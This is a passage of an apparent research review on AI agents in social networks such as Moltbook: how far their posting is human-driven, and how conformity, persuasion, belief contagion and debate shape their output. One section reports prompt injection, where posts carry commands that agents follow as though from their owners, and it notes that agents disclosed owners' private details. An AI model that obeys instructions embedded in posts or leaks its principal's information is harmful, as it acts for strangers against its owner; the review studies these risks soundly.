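Every agent fetched the same files, so no group kept the old instructions. Researchers can partly make up for this by comparing what a change should affect with what it shouldn't, as with crypto and other posts above. The limits of 8 February covered only newcomers, so established agents would be a natural comparison group. Moltbook's operators could test the effect of a new checklist by sending it to a randomly chosen half of the agents and the old one to the rest.

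### Using the timing of posts to detect humans

An owner can tell an agent what to post at any time, whereas a heartbeat comes at regular intervals. Ning Li used this difference to estimate how many agents acted on their own. The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (average gap)

Ning Li counted agents as autonomous if the gaps between their posts had a coefficient of variation (CoV) below 0.5, and as human-influenced if it was above 1. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a CoV of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which also average four hours, have a CoV well above 1.

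The data cover Moltbook's first two weeks. Of 55,932 authors, 9,838 had written the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, while the other 29.9% fell in between.

These shares are unreliable, because agents that nobody prompts can also post irregularly. Suppose an agent wakes up exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time. Its expected CoV is about √(1 − p), or 0.71 if it posts on half of its visits. It would count as autonomous only if it posted on more than three quarters of its visits.

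The outage could give an otherwise perfectly regular agent a CoV above 1. Ning Li describes a 44-hour shutdown, though the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart. An agent with twenty gaps of four hours and one of 68 hours has a CoV of 1.9, or 1.4 if the long gap is 44 hours. The paper describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage.

Moltbook's own change of schedule has a similar effect. An agent that posted every four hours for two days and then every 30 minutes for one day would have a CoV of 1.2. It would count as human-influenced, even though the variation came from following the new checklist exactly.

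Ning Li tried to validate the method with the outage. When Moltbook came back, owners had to log their agents in again, so accounts with attentive owners should have returned first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. However, any account that posted both before and after the outage has a very long gap between posts, which by itself makes its timing irregular. Li also argues elsewhere in the paper that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did, which is the opposite of what the validation requires.

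Irregular timing also doesn't mean that a person wrote or requested each post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active persistent agents had irregular timing, and they took the rapid bursts as a sign of automated scripts. Running a script is a form of human control, but it is very different from dictating a post.

### Who started the viral episodes

Moltbook became famous because its agents seemed to be founding religions and plotting against people. Ning Li searched for the first post on each of six such themes, examined the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after the outage.

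| Theme | First author's timing | Share of content before → after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% | Probably human |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% | Probably human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell 2.5-fold | Probably human |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 0.43% → 0.06% | Probably human |
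| Stories about "my human" | Not classified | 17.2% → 4.4% | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 0.75% → 0.48% | Unclear |

The verdicts on the first three depend on the doubtful timing measure. The fourth verdict depends on the fall in popularity, but all six themes became less common, as passing fashions do. Finding the first post by keyword is also unreliable. The keyword list for consciousness includes ordinary words such as "existence", and its earliest match was a post on error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI.

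The case of "my human" is much more convincing, because the phrase comes from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that an agent "share something you helped your human with today". Thousands of agents may have used the phrase because they read the same file, rather than because they had developed a shared culture.

Other evidence of human involvement doesn't depend on timing. Ning Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million registered agents, and 404 Media, which reported that the exposed database let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

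Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost all of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles controlled just one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71.1% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no description. The four accounts that posted 118,000 comments in a day often commented on the same post within seconds of each other, so they probably had the same operator.

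### What human involvement means for claims about agents

*MoltNet* found that agents post more after a success, but this could partly be because their owners noticed the votes and asked for more posts. An owner may also have invented Crustafarianism as a joke. Such cases aren't evidence that agents developed these behaviours by themselves.

Agents can still influence one another when a human started the topic. If an owner dictated the first Crustafarian post and a thousand agents then joined in on their own, a post would still have influenced them. Ning Li found that 91% of the content on the six themes was posts and 9% was replies, which Li interprets as broadcasting by humans. But an agent that reads about a new religion can write its own post about it instead of replying.

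Human involvement also weakens the negative results. Li, Li and Zhou's test of votes included all sufficiently busy accounts, so scripts and human-run accounts among them could have diluted a real response. Repeating the test on accounts known to be autonomous would help, but researchers cannot reliably identify them from public data. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* also notes that Moltbook does not verify whether an agent is autonomous, human-directed or human-operated.

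Owners also influence agents without dictating anything. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the posts of 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets, using 43 features such as topics, emotional tone and average word length. Agents resembled their owners on 37 of them. The correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, but they disappeared when the researchers paired agents with random owners. Most of the correlations remained after the researchers excluded the 2,142 agents with the most irregular timing.

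This contradicts Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that an owner's identity has no measurable effect on an agent's behaviour. They mainly compared short profile descriptions, which contain much less information than posts and tweets. However, some of the tweets in Luo and colleagues' data may have been posted after the agent's launch, so part of the resemblance could come from owners tweeting about what their agents were doing.

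Luo and colleagues also found that 34.6% of agents had revealed personal information about their owners, such as their job, health or finances, that wasn't in the agent's public description. An LLM did the labelling, so the exact share is uncertain. But agents that reveal such facts are passing on information from their private context, which is evidence against the idea that they only produce generic text.

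### An experiment with deployed agents

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, published in May 2026, Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and controlled the agents' instructions themselves. Each agent woke up about every 20 minutes, for roughly 400 sessions in total, and followed the same seven-step checklist.

One agent was a control with OpenClaw's default files and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four others had different persona files: Oracle spoke rarely and briefly, Explainer was helpful and wordy, Contrarian liked to argue, and Mirror was agreeable. Four used other models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. The last four had different operating rules in AGENTS.md. Two were free to act on their own judgement, while two had to check each action for accuracy,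 safety and validity. Only one agent in each pair kept its memory between sessions.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Questions per 100 sentences | Phrases of disagreement per 100 sentences | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (4 agents) | 9–261 | 0–23 | 3–33 | 4–9 |
| Model (4 agents) | 96–216 | 0–3 | 14–20 | 1–6 |
| Operating rules (4 agents) | 66–93 | 5–19 | 5–7 | 4–11 |
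| Control (1 agent) | 92 | 8 | 11 | 8 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file has the largest effect, with a 28-fold difference in length between Oracle and Explainer. Most of that difference comes from Oracle, whose instructions called for few words. Without Oracle, the longest average among the persona agents is about three times the shortest, compared with 2.3 times among the four models and 1.4 times among the agents with different rules. Contrarian is more interesting because it used about three times as many phrases of disagreement as the control and asked three times as many questions.

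The guardrails had no clear effect of their own. The two agents with guardrails used 4 and 11 submolts, and the two without used 5 and 8. Each condition had only one agent, so these differences could be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests or standardised effect sizes, so the ranges in the table are the only measure of how large the effects were.

The prompts that woke the agents also differed. The control and the persona agents received a reminder to engage according to their personality, while the agents with other models were only told to engage with the platform. Some of the difference between those models and the control may come from this wording.

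Even so, a gap as large as the one between Oracle and Explainer is very unlikely to be chance, and both agents had access to the same site at the same time. The experiment is good evidence that a persona file can strongly shape what an agent writes. It doesn't show whether agents respond to votes or to each other, because Wilson and colleagues measured neither. Their checklist included upvoting interesting posts, so counting each agent's votes would have been a useful test of whether agents do this.

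### Posts that act as instructions

A model receives both a checklist and other agents' posts as text in its context, so it may follow a command in a post as though it came from the owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Ning Li cites a report in which the Simula Research Laboratory found such commands in 2.6% of content on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk (2026)* describes how people got around Moltbook's verification to publish large amounts of spam and posts with embedded instructions.

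Security researchers have also seen agents act outside Moltbook after reading posts there. Tests of posts' subjects and wording can't detect this kind of peer influence.

### Why agents can follow instructions and ignore votes

In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined how OpenClaw assembles the text a model receives. They argue that an agent's output depends mainly on its identity files, its instructions and whatever else is in its context at that moment. Apparent social learning may be a short-lived reaction to text the agent has just read. Inspecting the software can't show how much each piece of text affects the output, but the persona experiment suggests that identity files affect it a lot.

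Instructions have advantages over votes as a way to influence an agent. The persona file and the checklist are loaded into the agent's context each session, so the agent does not have to remember them. If the owner deletes a line, its effect can disappear at the next session. A vote from last week affects the agent only if the agent looks it up or has made a note of it.

An instruction also specifies what to do. "Keep your posts under 50 words" is easy to follow, but an agent can't tell from a score of 3 whether readers liked the subject, the joke or the length. To learn from scores, it would have to compare several posts and guess what made the difference. It would also need a reason to want a higher score, and Moltbook's instructions don't give it one.

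Agents don't always follow a platform's suggestions, even when doing so might earn them more votes. Ning Li found that only 2.5% of posts matched phrases linked to three of Moltbook's suggested topics, although these posts averaged 38 upvotes, compared with 8 for the rest. Early posts received more votes in general, which may explain part of that gap.

An owner could connect an agent's scores to what it posts by adding a line to its checklist such as "Look up the scores of your last ten posts and write more of what did well". The model would then have the scores in its context, along with an instruction to use them. An agent that had ignored votes for months might start responding to them at its next heartbeat, with no change to its model.

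## Laboratory experiments on conformity and persuasion

Researchers can rarely tell what was in an agent's context when it wrote a post on Moltbook. In a laboratory, they write the context themselves, so they can compare a model's responses with and without other agents' messages. These experiments have found that a few lines about what others think can change a model's answer. They mostly test the last of the four steps from a message to a changed action, because the researchers deliver the message themselves and usually ask for a response immediately.

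### Following a wrong majority

The psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiments on conformity, the tendency to go along with a group. People had to say which line matched a reference line after several others, who were secretly working with Asch, had given the same wrong answer. In such experiments, people's error rate typically levels off at 30–40% once three or four others have answered wrongly.

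Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, adapted the design for twelve open models that can process images. In the main task, the model saw a reference colour and two coloured squares, A and B, and had to identify the matching square. Other versions used line lengths or the number of dots in a box. The prompt listed replies from up to ten other participants, such as "I think the answer is B", before asking for the model's answer. The researchers wrote these replies, and in the basic test all were wrong. They used only images that the model always judged correctly without them, so the replies must have caused any errors.

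All the models made more errors as the number of wrong replies grew. For most, the error rate kept rising up to ten replies, and for some it came close to 100%. For a few of the larger models it levelled off earlier, as it does for people. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of size. Its abstract says larger models conform less on simple tasks, but its discussion says small and large models conform to a similar degree.

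The replies had much more influence when they agreed with each other. In tests on the model Qwen2.5 32B, the error rate fell markedly when just a fifth of the replies were correct, and evenly split replies had almost no effect. Bellina and colleagues interpret this as a response to disagreement within the group. A simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns, so a model is more likely to answer B after a column of Bs than after a mixture of As and Bs.

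Copying can't be the whole explanation, because conformity also changed when the prompt described the same replies differently. Models conformed about 15% more on average when the prompt attributed the replies to authorities such as scientists or judges, and less when it attributed them to children or chatbots. They conformed more when the other participants supposedly belonged to their own group, even if the group was defined only by a letter. Most models also conformed more when the prompt said that others would see their answer.

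The result for chatbots matters for agent-only networks, where all the other users are supposed to be AI agents. An agent that has this information may give the other users' comments less weight than the main experiment suggests, because the prompt in that experiment only called the others "participants".

Models also conformed more when the two colours were harder to tell apart, but their confidence in the right answer had no consistent effect. Models conform on tasks without pictures too. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found that every model they tested conformed to the majority to some degree across different domains of knowledge, whether or not its first answer had been right.

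### Persuasion in small networks

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) imitated a social network more closely than a list of one-line replies does. Its agents could post, comment, like, repost and follow each other for ten rounds. The networks had 18 to 42 agents and copied the pattern of who followed whom in five groups of Twitter users. In one set-up, a single persuader argued for a policy statement, such as "A carbon tax should be imposed on all fossil fuel emissions". In the other, a second persuader argued against it.

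The researchers used 55 statements and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran every combination of set-up, network, model and statement twice, for a total of 4,400 runs.

After each round, they asked every agent except the persuaders how far it agreed with the statement, with seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They didn't simply record the agent's choice. They read the probability that the model gave to each option and calculated a weighted average:

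b = Σ p_k (k − 1)/6

where p_k is the probability of option k. The score b runs from 0 for certain strong disagreement to 1 for certain strong agreement, and 0.5 is neutral. Suppose a model gives 50% to "somewhat agree" (option 6), 30% to "lean to agree" (option 5) and 20% to "neutral" (option 4). Its score is 0.5 × 5/6 + 0.3 × 4/6 + 0.2 × 3/6, or about 0.72. If the first two probabilities later become 70% and 10%, the score rises to 0.75, although the most likely answer is still "somewhat agree". The method can therefore detect shifts that an ordinary survey question would miss.

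With one persuader, 69–83% of agents in the four sparser networks raised their score by at least 0.10, depending on the model. In the densest network, only 22–52% did. The paper's explanation is that each agent there was connected to nearly all the others, and their messages weakened the persuader's influence.

The starting scores are another possible explanation. The researchers set them between 0.1 and 0.9 according to how close an agent was to the persuader in the network, so almost every agent in the densest network already agreed with the statement at the start. An agent that starts at 0.85 has to reach 0.95 to count as persuaded, and one that starts at 0.9 has to reach complete certainty.

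The opposite problem may occur at the lower end. Agents with a starting score below 0.3 received a persona with no strong opinion, which corresponds to 0.5 on the question's scale. The paper describes a stance check before the first round, but it uses the same symbol for the measured score and the assigned score, so it is unclear which was the baseline. If it was the assigned score, an agent assigned 0.2 that answered "neutral" would appear to have moved 0.3 towards the persuader without reading anything from it.

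Another result also weakens the 69–83% as evidence of persuasion. With one persuader, agents that saw more of its posts in a round did not consistently move further towards it.

The results with two persuaders are firmer. In all four models, each additional post that an agent saw from a persuader was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's position, even after the researchers controlled for the agent, the round, the network, the topic and the agent's previous score. An agent saw about 50 posts from each persuader over the ten rounds. The researchers estimate that these add up to a shift of 0.16–0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22–0.32 towards the opponent. Posts in which ordinary agents passed on a persuader's position generally had much smaller effects. However, exposure wasn't random, because agents' own follows and comments influenced what they saw next.

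The two sides pulled agents' opinions in opposite directions, so the opinions ended up close to the model's prior view, which is the score it gave the same statement without a persona or a feed. This resembles the result for evenly split replies in the colour task. A model that reads equally strong arguments on both sides seems to give the answer it would have given without them. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes a similar tension between following the majority and a built-in bias, across nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions.

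### Shifts that never appear in posts

The agents in the persuasion experiment seldom wrote that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18% of their messages announced a reversal of position and 0.11% a hardening, while 12.4% expressed a softening. Yet in the second and third rounds, 94% of messages used at least one technique a persuader had already used, such as an appeal to authority or to what most people think. *Belief Cascades* concludes that researchers who read only the text would miss important shifts.

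Studies of Moltbook that compare the wording or embeddings of posts can miss changes in agents' opinions. An agent might write about carbon taxes in much the same words before and after reading an argument against them, but answer a direct question about them differently. Li, Li and Zhou's finding that agents' posts don't become more similar to the posts they comment on doesn't rule out such a change.

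But a shift in a survey score may not matter either. If an agent's posts, votes and other actions stay the same, the shift makes no difference to anyone on the network. It could still matter later, for example if the agent's owner asks it for advice on how to vote. To find out, researchers would have to measure what the agent does in such situations as well as how it answers the seven-option question.

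### How many peers it takes to adopt a claim

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 measured how one agent responds to different numbers of peers and then used the result to simulate whole networks. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, used claims about the next day's temperature in Boston, which a model can't have learned in training. They told the agent in the prompt that k of its ten peers had accepted the claim and that the others had not weighed in. The agent had to answer ADOPT or DECLINE.

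A model gives each possible next word a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a more likely word. If ℓ_A is the logit for ADOPT and ℓ_D the logit for DECLINE, the probability of adopting the claim is

p(k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ_A − ℓ_D))

As k increased, this probability followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at first, rises steeply and then flattens out. Banerjee and Moghaddas call the value of k at which the probability reaches 50% the threshold. For the model Mistral 7B, the threshold was 2.1 peers for a plausible temperature, 5.2 for a borderline one and 9.9 for an implausible one.

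A simple formula for such a curve is p(k) = 1/(1 + e^(−s(k − θ))), where p(k) is the probability that an agent accepts a claim when k peers favour it, θ is the threshold and s sets how steep the curve is. With the borderline threshold of 5.2 and an assumed s of 1.5, the probability is about 4% with three peers in favour, 43% with five and 94% with seven. Most of the increase therefore comes after the third peer, and a researcher who averaged over agents that had each seen only one or two messages would wrongly conclude that agents ignore each other.

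The threshold also depended on the source. The study's main model, the small Qwen2.5 3B, accepted a plausible claim when it had the support of three experts, or of 9.4 peers whom the prompt described as unreliable. The agent's own persona mattered even more. Credulous agents accepted any claim from a single peer, while sceptical agents accepted none, however many peers did.

In simulated networks of 30 agents, claims spread further when an agent's neighbours were also each other's neighbours. With the main model, claims reached 67% of agents in these clustered networks and 43% in almost random networks with the same number of links. This would happen if agents needed to hear a claim from more than one neighbour before believing it. When two believers share most of their neighbours, those neighbours hear the claim twice, which may be enough to convince them, whereas in a random network most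 of the believers' neighbours would hear it only once.

Once everyone believed a claim, it was hard to dislodge. The researchers added agents that always believed the claim until the whole network did, then gradually removed them. The remaining agents still believed it after all the added ones were gone. They did not have to remember anything, because the simulation recorded who believed what and told each believer that it already held the belief and how many of its neighbours shared it. The experiment therefore shows that agents can sustain a belief by endorsing it to one another, but it doesn't show that a single agent would still hold it in a later session.

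### Herding on likes and shares

Herding means following the visible choices of others, for example by liking a post because it already has likes. An early test of herding in AI agents used OASIS, a 2024 simulator built for up to a million agents. Some comments started with a like or dislike, as in an experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor on a real news site. The agents followed initial dislikes more readily than people had.

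Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured herding in much more detail, using reshares instead of likes. They showed Mistral 7B one of four short political posts, told it that m of the k accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would reshare it. They repeated the question 200 times for each combination of m and k, up to k = 155, and took the fraction of YES answers as the probability f(m, k) of resharing.

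The probability that an agent shared a post depended on its number of contacts as well as on the fraction of them that had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The content mattered most for agents with few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared the post, the agent passed on "Everybody should have the right to own a gun" 82% of the time, but it passed on the other posts, about migration and defunding the police, at most 23% of the time.

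Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulation converts every agent's neighbours into a count out of ten, so only the fraction who are believers affects the prompt. An agent with three believers among six neighbours gets the same prompt as one with thirty among sixty. Baumann and Starnini's results suggest that this simplification can give wrong predictions in networks where some agents have many more contacts than others. It is probably a smaller problem in Banerjee and Moghaddas's own networks, where agents had fairly similar numbers of neighbours.

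An agent in Baumann and Starnini's simulations gets a new chance to share each time another contact does. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of sharing after the first contact shares, 10% after the second and 20% after the third. The chance that it declines all three times is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%, so the chance that it shares at some point is 32%. Weak responses can add up in this way even if the agent has no memory. The formula requires that it has none, because an agent that remembered declining twice might well decline again to be consistent.

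As a result, a post could spread to at least half of a network of 1,000 agents in which a few had very many contacts. This happened once the proportion of agents that had shared the post at the start reached a threshold, which ranged from 5.6% to 14.7% depending on the post. The researchers could predict these outcomes closely from the responses of single agents. They note that this is expected, because each simulated agent knew only the post and the two counts. Agents on a real network would also have memories, different personas and the text of other agents' comments, each of which would make prediction harder.

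### Conventions and committed minorities

People in Britain drive on the left because everyone else there does. Researchers use the naming game to study how such conventions arise. In this game, two players each pick a word without knowing the other's choice. If the words match, both gain points, and if not, both lose a smaller number. Each then plays with someone else. The whole population often ends up using the same word, even though nobody asks the players to agree on one.

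Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had LLM agents play this game. According to Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, the agents settled on shared words by playing repeatedly in pairs. The populations also developed biases towards certain words that the agents didn't show individually. Another word could replace an established one if enough agents always used it. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model, compared with 25% in an experiment with people.

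Passaro and colleagues ran the game in populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Calling a model for every move was impractical, so they used tables of probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from four models. For every possible record of an agent's last five games, a table gives the probability that the model would choose each of two words. The update rule after each game is to add the result to the record, drop the oldest result and look up the new probability.

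A simplified version shows how tipping works. Suppose everyone says "his" except a committed minority that always says "her". Each ordinary agent remembers its last five partners and says "her" if at least three of them did. With 15% committed agents, the chance that at least three of five random partners were committed is only 2.7%. The few agents that switch make "her" slightly more common, so a few more switch, but the process stalls when about 20% of the population says "her". With 20% committed agents, the initial chance is 5.8%, and each round of switching causes more agents to switch until almost everyone says "her".

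The share of committed agents needed to change the established word also depended on their position. In the most unequal network, the median share was 3% if they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% if the researchers placed them at random and 35% if they had the fewest contacts. The share varied widely between models and words. In some cases the established word did not last even with no committed agents, while in others it changed only when almost the whole population was committed.

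### Whether the shape of the network matters

Passaro and colleagues conclude that anyone assessing the safety of a population of agents has to know who interacts with whom. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, reaches the opposite conclusion from a different task. Eight models with up to nine billion parameters stated how likely they thought a factual claim was, read another agent's estimate and then gave a revised one. If an agent's estimate goes from x to x′ after it reads a peer's estimate y, the weight it gives to the peer is

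λ = (x′ − x) / (y − x)

An agent's weight is the fraction of the distance to its peer's estimate that it moves. An agent that moves from 0.40 to 0.50 after reading 0.80 has a weight of 0.25. Standard theories of opinion require a weight between 0 and 1, so that people move part of the way towards each other. Dhayalkar found many violations in 73,080 exchanges. Some agents moved beyond their peer's estimate, which gives a weight above 1. Others moved away from it, which gives a negative weight. For example, an agent that moves from 0.40 to 0.35 after reading 0.80 has a weight of −0.125.

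The models' estimates also tended to drift in one direction whatever their peers said. If the average estimate rises by 0.01 with every exchange, a population that starts at 0.30 will be certain that a claim is true after 70 exchanges, even if it is false. In simulations with 10,000 agents, four of the eight models ended up confidently believing false claims, and the network's structure explained almost none of the outcome.

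The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different outcomes. Dhayalkar looked mainly at what the population ended up believing. By that measure, the network seldom mattered in the naming game either. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always led to agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The network mostly affected how long agreement took and how easily a minority could overturn it. Agreement took up to twelve times longer on the sparsest network. Together, the studies suggest that a model's own tendencies usually determine what a population settles on, while the network affects how quickly and how firmly it settles.

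### What would carry over to an open platform

All these experiments give the agent social information and ask for a response while that information is still in its context. In the colour task, the wrong replies are in the same prompt as the question. In the persuasion experiment, the agent's feed is still in its context when it answers the stance question. The effect could disappear once those messages are gone. The persuasion experiment runs for ten rounds, but the simulator carries each agent's opinion from one round to the next by turning its current score into a line of its persona, such as "You somewhat agree with the statement". On Moltbook, no program updates an agent's persona file after it reads a persuasive post. A better test would ask the question in a new session, where the agent has only the notes it chose to keep.

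Some of the prompts also tell agents to take their peers into account. Banerjee and Moghaddas's standard persona includes the sentence "If enough trusted peers accept a claim, you tend to accept it too", so an agent that does this is following the researchers' instruction as well as its peers. Baumann and Starnini's agents had to act as users trying to maximise engagement, and agents in the naming game scored points for matching their partner. A Moltbook agent gets no points for agreeing, and it seldom sees a statement that seven of its ten peers accept a claim. It would have to work that out from a feed of posts on unrelated subjects.

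Another limitation is that all the models tested came out in 2025 or earlier, so the size of these effects is unknown in the far more capable models that owners can now use for their agents. The persuasion experiment used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, and much of the other work used models with ten billion parameters or fewer. Being surer of their own judgement might not help more capable models resist a wrong majority, because Bellina and colleagues found no consistent link between confidence and conformity.

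The laboratory result most likely to carry over to social networks is that agents respond to the text they see when they write. This fits the finding that Moltbook agents tend to match the tone of the posts they answer. The influence should be greatest in threads where all the earlier commenters agree, which may be common, since agents rarely seem to contradict each other. An agent that sees a mix of views in its feed should mostly write what it would have written anyway, given its model and persona. Li, Li and Zhou's tests average over an agent's next ten or twenty posts, so they would then detect almost no effect, even if the agent had followed the majority in several threads during that period.

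Herding could also carry over to Moltbook, because it doesn't require agents to remember anything. Moltbook stores upvotes, so an agent that arrives a day later can still follow them if its feed includes the scores. An experiment that assigned upvotes at random to measure feedback responses could also test for herding by counting the upvotes that other agents added.

The tipping points seen in the naming game are harder to apply to Moltbook. Minorities succeeded in the game because the other agents gained from matching them and kept a record of their last five games. Moltbook also has accounts that repeat one message regardless of what others do, such as the scripts behind much of its spam. But without a reason to match and a record of past encounters, an agent can read the same message many times and still have no cause to repeat it.

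## Laboratory experiments on passing facts between agents

The conformity experiments show that an agent can follow a majority without learning anything about the question. To test whether agents can also inform each other, researchers give one agent a fact that another lacks, let the two communicate, and check what the second agent knows afterwards. Agents usually learn a fact that is sent to them, but they are much worse at working out which of their own facts the others are missing.

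### A test for whether a message informed its receiver

Let X be everything the receiver knew before a message arrived, M the message, and Y the receiver's later answer to a question. The message made a difference if Y depends on M even when X stays the same. Conditional mutual information measures this dependence:

I(Y; M | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, M)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an answer is "yes" with probability p and otherwise "no", its entropy is

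H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The uncertainty H is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the receiver's answer, Y, given only X, and H(Y | X, M) is the uncertainty given both X and the message, M.

Suppose an agent has to say whether a backup program has moved its settings folder. It doesn't know, so it says "yes" half the time, and H(Y | X) is 1 bit. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to move the folder, and a second agent looks and reports what it found. If the first agent repeats the reported answer 90% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so I(Y; M | X) is 0.53 bits. I(Y; M | X) is zero if the first agent ignores the message and keeps guessing, or if it had already looked for itself and always answers according to what it saw, because in both cases the message doesn't affect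 its answer.

The coin toss is important because two agents on Moltbook may agree only because both read the same news. The score doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so a lie that the agent repeats 90% of the time would also score 0.53 bits. The measure also doesn't separate learning from conformity, because a bare "I think yes" can change an answer too. A question whose answer the receiver could hardly guess, such as the name of the new folder, would better show that a fact has passed.

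### Sending facts and sending estimates

Some messages leave out the information the receiver needs. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe two agents that must decide whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent alone puts the chance of a match at 50%. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help, because each agent would have said 50% whichever type it knew about. If one agent instead names the type it knows about, the other can tell whether the two match.

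Chu and Shen tested three fairly small open models on a harder version, which added capacity and temperature to connector type. Combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that received the specifications themselves gave the right answer in all 60. In another task, each agent had an independent sensor reading of the same machine. Estimates were enough there because each one reflected what the agent had seen.

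The sender may also not know which fact the receiver needs. In a third task, one agent had a table of 16 or 64 repair decisions and the other had the error code to look up. Their messages could total at most 64 tokens. Chu and Shen's two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the agent with the code asked first, and 74 when the other agent had to send rows without knowing the code. Writing the table more compactly removed the advantage of asking first, because the whole table then fitted into the message. The third model, Gemma, gained nothing from asking, because it left the code out of its question in 32 of 50 exchanges.

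An agent posting on Moltbook is in the same position as the agent with the table. It doesn't know who will read the post or what they need, and readers rarely ask.

### What copies of one model can tell each other

Suppose two agents run on the same model and have exactly the same context. Whatever the first one writes depends on the model, the context and the random choices that the software makes when it picks words. The second agent already has the model and the context, and the random choices are unrelated to anything in the world. If W is a fact about the world, such as where the settings folder is, then

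I(W; M | X) = 0

The message therefore gives the second agent no new evidence about W. It may still change the second agent's answer, so I(Y; M | X) can be positive. In that case, the first agent has influenced the second without informing it about W.

Real agents can benefit from talking to a copy of themselves, because they don't draw every conclusion that their context allows. One copy may find a proof or notice a mistake that the other missed, but neither has new facts to give the other. On Moltbook, where many agents share a few models, most of the new information an agent can give the others must come from its owner, its files and what it has done.

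### Why debate need not improve an answer

Debate among copies of one model is a popular way to try to improve answers. Several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that the revising adds little and that most of the benefit comes from taking a majority vote.

Their model represents an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's count for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

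Five such agents might all have counts of 3 and 2. On average, three answer correctly and two don't, so the expected new counts are 6 and 4, and the expected belief in the right answer is still 60%. But in any one round, the belief could by chance rise to 80% if all five answer correctly, or fall to 40% if only one does.

More generally, let S be the sum of an agent's counts, p its belief in the right answer, n the number of answers it reads, and q the average belief of the agents that gave them. The agent's expected belief after the round is

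E[new p] = (S p + n q) / (S + n)

If q equals p, this is p. A quantity whose expected next value equals its current value is called a martingale. For example, a gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair.

Debate can make a later vote less useful. If five agents are each right 60% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they first talk until they all agree, without improving their average accuracy, the group is right only 60% of the time. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) makes the similar point that debate may change how correlated agents' answers are without making them more correct on average.

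Choi and colleagues' experiments mostly fit the theory. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, with five agents in each group:

| Model | Single agent | Best form of debate | Majority vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Arithmetic was an exception, and debate seems to have lowered accuracy there. A single agent got 81% of the problems right, while Qwen groups in which every agent read all the others' answers got 76% after two rounds and 67% after three.

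Other researchers have found ways to make debate more useful. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the expected belief rises if agents state how confident they are and tend to be more confident when they are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) reports a similar rise from training agents to criticise answers well.

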